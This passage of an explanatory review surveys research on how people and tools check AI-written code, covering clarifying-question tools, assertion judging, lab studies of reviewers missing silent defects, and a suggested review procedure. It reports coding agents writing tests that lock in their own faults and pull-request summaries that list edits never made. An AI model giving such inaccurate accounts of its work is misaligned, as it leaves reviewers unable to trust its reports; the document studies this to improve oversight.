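This system raised the share of programs that passed all the checks from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and tasks. These figures come from a simulated user with access to a correct solution. In the study with people, four experienced and four inexperienced programmers worked on eight tasks that the AI had initially failed. Each person used this system for two tasks, TiCoder for two and two other methods for the rest. Participants rated this system highest for finding problems, understanding the code and confidence in it. It also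 gave a better combination of time and correctness on longer tasks, but slowed people down on short ones. With only 16 attempts per method, the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

The number of questions is a serious drawback. With GPT-5.4, the system asked about 9 questions per task on ordinary programming problems and 86 on complex finance programs. At an assumed 20 seconds each, 86 questions would take almost half an hour to answer. Between 55% and 66% of the questions led to a change in the code, so a good share of that time is spent on code that was already fine.

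### Whether people can judge the smaller question

All these tools assume that people judge a small statement about a program more reliably than they judge the program itself. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge one kind of small statement, the assertion. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must be true, such as that the result is in order. If it isn't true, the program reports an error.

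The experiment had 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. The researchers gave each programmer ten short functions and told them to assume the functions were correct. Each function came with an AI-written assertion about its result, and the programmers judged whether the assertion was accurate. About half of the assertions were wrong. Some assertions had a comment explaining them in English, and the researchers varied whether the comment matched the assertion.

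Programmers correctly judged 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They took 123 seconds on average to spot an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one. More experienced programmers didn't do noticeably better.

The gap was largest for a function that returns the numbers two lists have in common, without repeats. The faulty assertion didn't account for repeats in the first list. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two 1s. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion realised it was wrong, whereas 92% recognised the correct assertion for the same function.

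At these rates, a person's approval is weak evidence that an assertion is correct. If 10% of an AI's assertions were wrong and programmers judged them as they did here, about 7% of the assertions they approved would still be wrong, and 83% of those they rejected would be correct.

Comments didn't help overall. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required were worse than exact ones, and people who saw them were more confident than people who saw no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99 out of 5). This supports Yuan and colleagues' decision to avoid loose summaries. But exact comments didn't significantly improve accuracy over no comment, so an exact description may not be enough.

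The assertions came from older models, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. That wouldn't make people better at spotting the remaining mistakes, which may be subtler. Kaufman and colleagues designed the experiment to study comments, and analysed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions only after noticing it. The gap is large enough that I doubt it is a fluke, but it deserves its own study.

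These results concern assertions, which must hold for every input, so they don't rule out TiCoder or pick, which ask about one input at a time. Ten more programmers thought aloud while judging assertions. When they decided one was wrong, they had usually worked through a specific example that broke it, mostly to confirm an existing suspicion. TiCoder and pick show users specific examples before they suspect anything. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of question directly, but the evidence favours asking about examples.

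### Wrong answers and missing questions

If the gym's user mistakenly answers "pass" to the question about back-to-back classes, TiCoder removes B and D. After the next question, only A remains, which is the program with the silent defect. TiCoder also saves the mistaken answer as an approved test, so if somebody later fixes the defect by changing `<=` to `<`, that test will fail and make the fix look like a new bug.

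When one vote is enough to eliminate a candidate program, a single wrong "pass" or "fail" removes every correct one, so the risk grows with the number of questions. If a user answers each question correctly 95% of the time, independently, a correct candidate survives two questions 90% of the time and fourteen questions only 49% of the time. Under pick's rule, which takes two votes to eliminate a candidate, it survives fourteen questions 85% of the time. In early trials, when one vote was enough, many users eliminated every candidate. But the two-vote rule keeps wrong candidates for longer, so users have to judge more examples. An "unsure" button also helps, if people realise when they are unsure.

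Users can answer every question correctly and still miss a defect if none of the questions touches it. If all four of the gym's candidates used `<=`, they would all merge back-to-back classes, and the test for that case would score 0. TiCoder would ask about it only after every test on which the candidates disagreed. Candidates from the same model may well share a misreading, because they all come from the same ambiguous sentence. With the dates, pick's candidates were wrong in different ways, which probably made it easier for users to reject them all. Users of pick can also add their own examples, but that helps only if they think of the right case.

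Writing more tests doesn't necessarily fill the gap. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) measured how well coding agents could write tests for 165 applications from a written specification. On average, 88% of the tests were valid, but even the best agent's tests caught only 55% of the planted faults, so a user could approve every valid test and still have a faulty program. The agents often wrote too few tests and missed the combinations of inputs that would have exposed a fault.

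### When the agent writes both the code and the tests

An agent that tests its own code may build its mistake into the tests, as in the earlier gym example. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) calls this a fault-enforcing test, meaning one that passes on the faulty program and fails on the corrected one.

Researchers planted faults in 145 past changes to three large open-source projects, choosing faults that the projects' existing tests missed. A language model then wrote new tests from the faulty code and revised each one until it passed, as many test-writing tools do. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced it. The model never saw a separate statement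 of what the code was meant to do, so an agent with a clear specification should do better. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that deriving expected results from a written description caught more faults, but people still had to check those results.

Current agents have trouble even with detailed specifications. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build 73 software features in stages, then ran tests that the agents couldn't see. In 73.8% of stages, the agent finished with its own tests passing. The new behaviour passed the hidden tests in 52.7% of those stages, compared with 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, the figures were 68.6% and 68.1%, so its own test results were almost no help in judging whether the code was right. When an agent's own tests passed in the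 stage right after one it had got wrong, the hidden tests passed only 24.5% of the time.

The hidden tests were strict, and some failures came from a missing name or a wrong type rather than a subtle mistake. But 45% of stages failed even when the agent's own tests covered every listed requirement. A test can cover the right requirement and still check for the wrong answer, so developers who read less code because the tests pass could miss errors.

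Real use can expose problems that such tests miss. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents wrote a program for building other software, and it passed all of their tests. But at first it could build little more than a simple C program, and adding the missing features took about another week. A test based on an agreed plan, described earlier, takes less work than real use and also gives independent evidence, as long as the agent can't edit the test.

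## Reviewing the finished code

People rarely accept an agent's finished code without further checks, even when its tests pass. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, which supplied the gym's faulty merging program, participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases with a silent defect, but fixed the defect in only 28.

### Where 71 reviews succeeded or failed

The 36 participants knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks, split into two rounds of three. In each round, the agent delivered one correct program, one with a silent defect and one that visibly failed the supplied checks. The order varied between participants. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and reopen the requirements. They had to get the supplied checks to pass before handing over a program.

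The researchers went through participants' messages, test inputs and edits to find out how far each review got:

| Stage | Cases that got this far |
|---|---|
| The program had a silent defect | 71 |
| The participant did some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| A check addressed a risk in the task's requirements | 40 |
| A check produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
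| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, for example by reading the code and editing it by hand, which makes 28.

Most of the failures happened early. In 29 of the 43, about two-thirds, nobody tested a specific way the program might be wrong. In 23 of those 29, people reran the example they had been given, asked the agent to "check" its work, or did something similarly general. In the other six, they relied on the required check alone. In five more failures, people tested a plausible risk that was unrelated to the defect.

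The remaining nine failures are more surprising. In five, the participant produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. In the other four, the participant recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

Telling people to check more would probably have helped little here, since they already did extra checks in 92% of cases. They needed a check that would give a different result if the program was wrong.

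### A test that can't fail and one that can

The billing task shows the difference. The program has to work out what each gym member owes. It should add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignores refunds as well. A simplified version might look like this:

```python
def member_totals(entries):
    totals = {}
    for member, status, amount in entries:
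        totals.setdefault(member, 0)
        if status == "approved":
            totals[member] += amount
        elif status in ("cancelled", "refunded"):
            continue
    return totals
```

Suppose a reviewer tries it on one member's account, with these invented amounts:

| Entries | Correct total | This program's total |
|---|---|---|
| $40 approved | $40 | $40 |
| $40 approved, $15 cancelled | $40 | $40 |
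| $40 approved, $40 refunded | $0 | $40 |

The test with the cancelled charge is sensible because the requirements mention cancellations. But a correct program and the faulty one both ignore cancelled charges, so both pass. The reviewer may well become more confident after checking one of the special cases, without learning whether the program handles refunds correctly.

Testing with a full refund exposes the defect, and the reviewer needs no arithmetic to know that a member who got all their money back owes nothing. A $15 refund would also produce a wrong total, but the reviewer would have to notice that $40 should have been $25. Some of the five people who misread output that revealed a defect might have done better with an input whose correct answer was obvious.

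Like this defect, those in the other tasks show up when a test includes two records that affect each other. The merging program goes wrong when two classes share a boundary. Another program goes wrong when a machine's status readings arrive out of order, and another when the same tag appears as "HIIT" and "hiit". An attendance program drops people who go to two classes, and a waiting-list program mishandles a member whose earlier request appears later in the list. A test with only unrelated records would usually miss these defects. This pattern may partly reflect how the researchers like to plant defects, but testing with related records is easy to try.

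### Confidence, time and skill

Participants' confidence was almost no help in identifying when they had failed to fix the defect. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they hadn't.

Ratings of thoroughness were a bit more informative. Sixteen people fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. Comparing ratings between people was much less useful, since people use the scale differently. Participants also gave these ratings at the end of each task, so finding the bug may itself have made them feel more thorough.

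People spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The extra time may be a result of catching the defect rather than the cause, because someone who finds a defect still has to repair it and test the repair, while someone who misses it hands the program over. If everyone looked at the code for 5.8 minutes and repairs took another five, we would see these same averages, even if looking for longer made no difference. Careful people may also both take longer and choose better tests.

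The differences between tasks also give reason to doubt that longer reviews catch more defects. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the merging program, where 1 in 12 caught the defect, and 6.1 minutes on billing, where 9 in 12 did. If every review had to last ten minutes, reviewers might just spend five more minutes rerunning the same example. An experiment that randomly assigned review times would help to show whether the extra time matters.

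Careless reviewers are also hard to spot from the logs of participants' activity. People who fixed the defect spent a larger share of the task not typing (62%, compared with 43% for those who didn't). They may have been reading and thinking, but some of that time could have been spent waiting for the agent to make a repair. Typing speed, cursor movement, eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

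People who rated themselves as more skilled programmers fixed a larger share of their silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57% (*p* = .041). These figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents showed no such relationship, which suggests that people don't learn to review code just by delegating a lot of it.

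### Better checks in the second round

Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks the second time, but the checks were better:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Did some extra check | 33 of 36 | 32 of 35 |
| Checked a relevant risk | 18 of 36 | 22 of 35 |
| Produced revealing evidence | 15 of 36 | 20 of 35 |
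| Recognised the defect | 11 of 36 | 19 of 35 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 of 36 | 18 of 35 |

After allowing for differences between tasks, the gains in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant, but the gains in relevant checks and revealing evidence were not. People improved most clearly at reading their own results, overlooking 4 of 15 pieces of revealing evidence in the first round and 1 of 20 in the second.

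Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had done. This may have taught them what a silent defect looks like. But they had also had more practice, and one participant said that the results made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Everyone saw their results before the second round, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. If the feedback helped, companies could try showing reviewers the defects they recently missed.

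A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a program that had failed its checks, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = .046), but the 11 cases come from just six people, who may have been weaker reviewers. The published totals for these 35 cases also seem to differ by one success, which matters in groups this small. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

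Other limits affect how well these results apply to ordinary work. Each task involved a single function and took minutes, and one participant admitted to making less effort because the stakes felt low. The researchers planted defects in two-thirds of the programs, presumably far more than a developer would expect from a good agent in late 2026. The overall success rate of 39% depends heavily on the choice of tasks, since some defects were much harder to find than others. The stages probably apply more widely than the percentages, since any reviewer who relies on tests has to run one that can reveal the defect and then understand the result.

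### Three shortcuts

Developers at work have much more code to review. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed described three ways to shorten a review, besides trusting the agreed plan.

Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said that bad test results were easier to spot than bad code. Another thought developers could treat the code as "a complete black box" if people took full responsibility for the test cases and those cases captured everything the designer wanted. That may be right, but those conditions are hard to meet. The billing program passed its supplied checks, but they lacked a refund test that would have exposed its defect.

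They also skimmed the code. One developer looked over the name and inputs of each function and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. Another did spot checks for missing files and had the agent draw diagrams of how data moved through large changes. Skimming is a quick way to notice that something is missing or doesn't belong. It won't reveal the refund defect, because the defective function has the same name, inputs and place in the diagram as the correct one.

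Skimming the agent's summary has a similar weakness. The 2026 paper *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* found that descriptions sometimes understated a change or listed edits the agent had never made, although only 1.7% of pull requests had a serious mismatch. Even an accurate summary may fit both the right program and a wrong one, as with the merging program.

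In unfamiliar areas, developers deferred to the agent. One said they usually had to trust it about code libraries they had never used. Another had released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that it "looked legit". A newcomer to Go might still not recognise a subtle mistake. A third developer gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when they agreed.

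### Why developers don't read everything

The developers reply that full review doesn't scale. One said that watching and critiquing every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast". Dhanorkar and colleagues broadly accept this and describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents.

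Simple arithmetic supports them. Assuming a careful reviewer gets through 300 lines an hour, the weekly output of 10,000 to 20,000 lines mentioned earlier would take 33 to 67 hours to read.

Reviewers seem to be looking less closely at code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked how many comments human reviewers left per line of changed code in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for those without. Comments are only a rough measure of attention. The fall in the second group also suggests that AI authorship isn't the whole explanation, unless AI wrote much of that code too.

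Scale is a good reason not to read every line, but it doesn't excuse all three shortcuts. Testing an equal refund takes about a minute. The laboratory participants had only one short function to review, and they still missed most of the silent defects. Just over half of Wu and colleagues' respondents (51%) said problems in plausible-looking code were hard to spot, and having less code to review doesn't remove that difficulty.

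Many reviewers say that they do hold AI-written code to a higher standard. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it:

| What is enough to approve | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |

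They were also more likely to block an AI-written change if they couldn't resolve a doubt in time (43.9%, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one). This seems like the right instinct, but it's hard to reconcile with the behavior of the developers who treated passing tests as proof. The two studies involved different people and were done about a year apart. They also differed in method. Rahman and colleagues collected reports of what reviewers do, whereas people in the laboratory often didn't get as far as one critical case.

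*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on suspicion of AI. In its experiment, 385 participants reviewed a change and decided whether to accept a suggested revision to it. Labelling the suggestion as AI-written rather than human-written had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect suggestions when the code was more complex. Asking the agent for simpler code may therefore improve a review more than reminding the reviewer that AI wrote it.

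### Rereading after every fix

The complaint described earlier, about rereading all of an agent's code after each correction, also applies to finished code. Suppose a change has 400 lines and the reviewer finds three problems, one after another. Rereading everything after each fix means reading 1,600 lines in total. If each fix alters 20 lines and the reviewer rereads only those, the total is 460. Reporting all three problems together would also help, since the reviewer would have only one new version to read.

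To safely read just the altered lines, the reviewer must be able to see exactly what has changed since the version they last read. An ordinary diff often compares the new code with the original project instead, so it shows all 400 lines again. A small edit can also break code that the agent didn't touch, so the reviewer should rerun every earlier test, including those that seemed uninformative. For example, an agent told to subtract refunds might start subtracting cancelled charges too. The test with the $15 cancellation, which couldn't reveal the original defect, would now fail because the total would drop from $40 to $25.

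Studies differ on whether AI adds review rounds. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. A study of one company by He and colleagues, which compared changes by the same author, found no increase. Even an 11.8% increase is modest, so rereading within each round may add more work than the extra rounds do.

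Engineers at Meta tested a tool that turns reviewers' comments into AI-written fixes. According to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviews took longer when the tool showed these fixes to reviewers, who felt responsible for checking them as well as the original code. The slowdown disappeared when the tool collapsed the fixes for reviewers and showed them in full only to the code's author, who still had to check them.

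### What can replace line-by-line reading

A woman without software training used agents to build a healthcare practice's system and had to find an alternative to reviewing the finished code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* reconstructs how she found one, using two interviews and six months of project records.

Her most useful habit was checking that the tests could detect failures. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she said. She had the system recreate a failure and confirmed that the matching test then failed. For the billing program, this would mean putting the refund defect back after the agent has fixed it. The test with an equal refund would fail, as it should, but the test with a cancelled charge would still pass, so it doesn't protect against that defect. Someone who can't read the program or the test can still do this by having an agent make the temporary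 change.

The agents that reviewed the code started without the conversation in which another agent had written it, so they didn't inherit that agent's explanations. She sometimes commissioned wider audits, and for difficult decisions she asked models from several companies the same question. When she confirmed a bug, an agent looked for similar ones elsewhere. She approved any lesson that future agents would read at the start of a session.

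After six months, the researchers compared the project's checks with four outside lists of security requirements and common weaknesses. The checks covered 69 of 84 items (82%), although nobody had consulted the lists when creating them. That is impressive for someone without training, but the comparison measured whether a check existed for each item, not whether the check worked. The lists are also public, so the models may have learned them during training.

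Some checks turned out to be misleading. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 20 of 100 checks had crashed and the other 80 had passed, such a report would display 100%. Together with the backup and repair failures described earlier, these incidents suggest four things to ask about any automatic check:

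- Does it test the result people care about, such as whether a backup can be restored, or only a sign of it?
- Is there evidence that it ran?
- Would a missing result be visible?
- Can a wrong result set off a harmful action before a person sees it?

This is a single case, and the operator helped create the process she described. Testing the tests is still a convincing idea, because each trial gives direct evidence of whether one test catches one fault.

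### How far to trust an AI reviewer

*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that agents should approve most changes by themselves, leaving people to review high-risk code, new designs and regulated systems. Human reviewers are slow, and open-source projects often have too few of them. Human review fell sharply at He and colleagues' company without a rise in the share of changes that developers undid, which gives the argument some support.

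However, current AI reviewers still miss many defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested them on changes with a known defect and gave them access to the whole project. Even the strongest found only about a third of the defects, so an AI reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a change has none. This doesn't show that people would do better, because the paper's abstract gives no human score on the same changes, and the laboratory participants' 39% comes from much easier material.

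A reviewer can miss bugs when it doesn't know what the code is supposed to do. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer found all five planted textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule. When the bugs involved rules specific to a field of business, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the rule was. On one function, the AI flagged something else in all five runs and declared the faulty calculation correct. Models from several companies showed a similar pattern. Each experiment used only five functions, but the result makes sense, because no reviewer can check code against a rule it hasn't been given. It's also a reason to be careful when two agents agree, since both may lack the same rule.

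### A review procedure

The steps below combine these findings. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and the evidence for the individual steps varies a lot.

1. Decide how much the change matters. A demo may need only a quick try, while code that charges customers deserves all the steps below. This is inferred from the earlier calculation of when a check is worth its time, and it matches what many developers already do.

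2. Ask the agent for small, simple changes. Researchers have tested this, though mostly on human-written code. Experiments covered by *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) found that people review large, complex changes less well. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), an experiment with 28 developers, splitting up a change led to fewer false alarms, though not to more defects found.

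3. Before reading the agent's explanation, write down a few cases that could go wrong and the right answer for each. For billing, one line might read "charge $40, refund $40, owes $0". It helps to include records that affect each other, such as duplicates or entries that share a boundary. This step is inferred. It addresses the most common failure in the laboratory, where people never tested a specific risk, but nobody has assigned reviewers to do it and counted the defects they caught.

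4. Run the cases and compare each result with the written answer. This has partial support. In the experiments with TiCoder and pick, people chose the right program more often when they judged specific examples, but those tools supplied the examples. Writing the answer down first should also make revealing output harder to misread, which is inferred.

5. Read the agent's tests before its code, and put a known fault back to see whether they catch it. People judge general statements about code poorly, as the experiment on assertions found, so a demonstration is better than an opinion that the test looks right. In an older experiment covered by the same literature review, reviewers who read the tests first found more defects in the tests and just as many in the main code. Deliberately recreating faults worked in the healthcare case, but that was a single project with no comparison.

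6. Read the code that the cases can't settle, starting where a mistake would do most damage. Running the billing program on a few accounts won't reveal that it also writes members' card numbers to a public log. Practitioners in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) designed a similar workflow, which moves from an overview to individual files and then to lines of code, and treats edits to rarely changed files as riskier. They proposed this order, but the design study didn't measure whether it catches more defects.

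7. In an unfamiliar area, ask someone who knows it, or give a separate AI reviewer the written requirements and follow up on whatever it finds. Researchers have tested AI reviewers, and the results support using them to find problems but not to certify that there are none. Preferring a knowledgeable person is inferred from the better results of skilled programmers in the laboratory.

8. After a fix, read everything that has changed since the last version reviewed and rerun all the cases. This is inferred. It saves the most time when the agent makes small edits and the cases cover the behaviour that matters, and if a fix rewrites half the program, the reviewer should treat it as a new change and go back to the second step.
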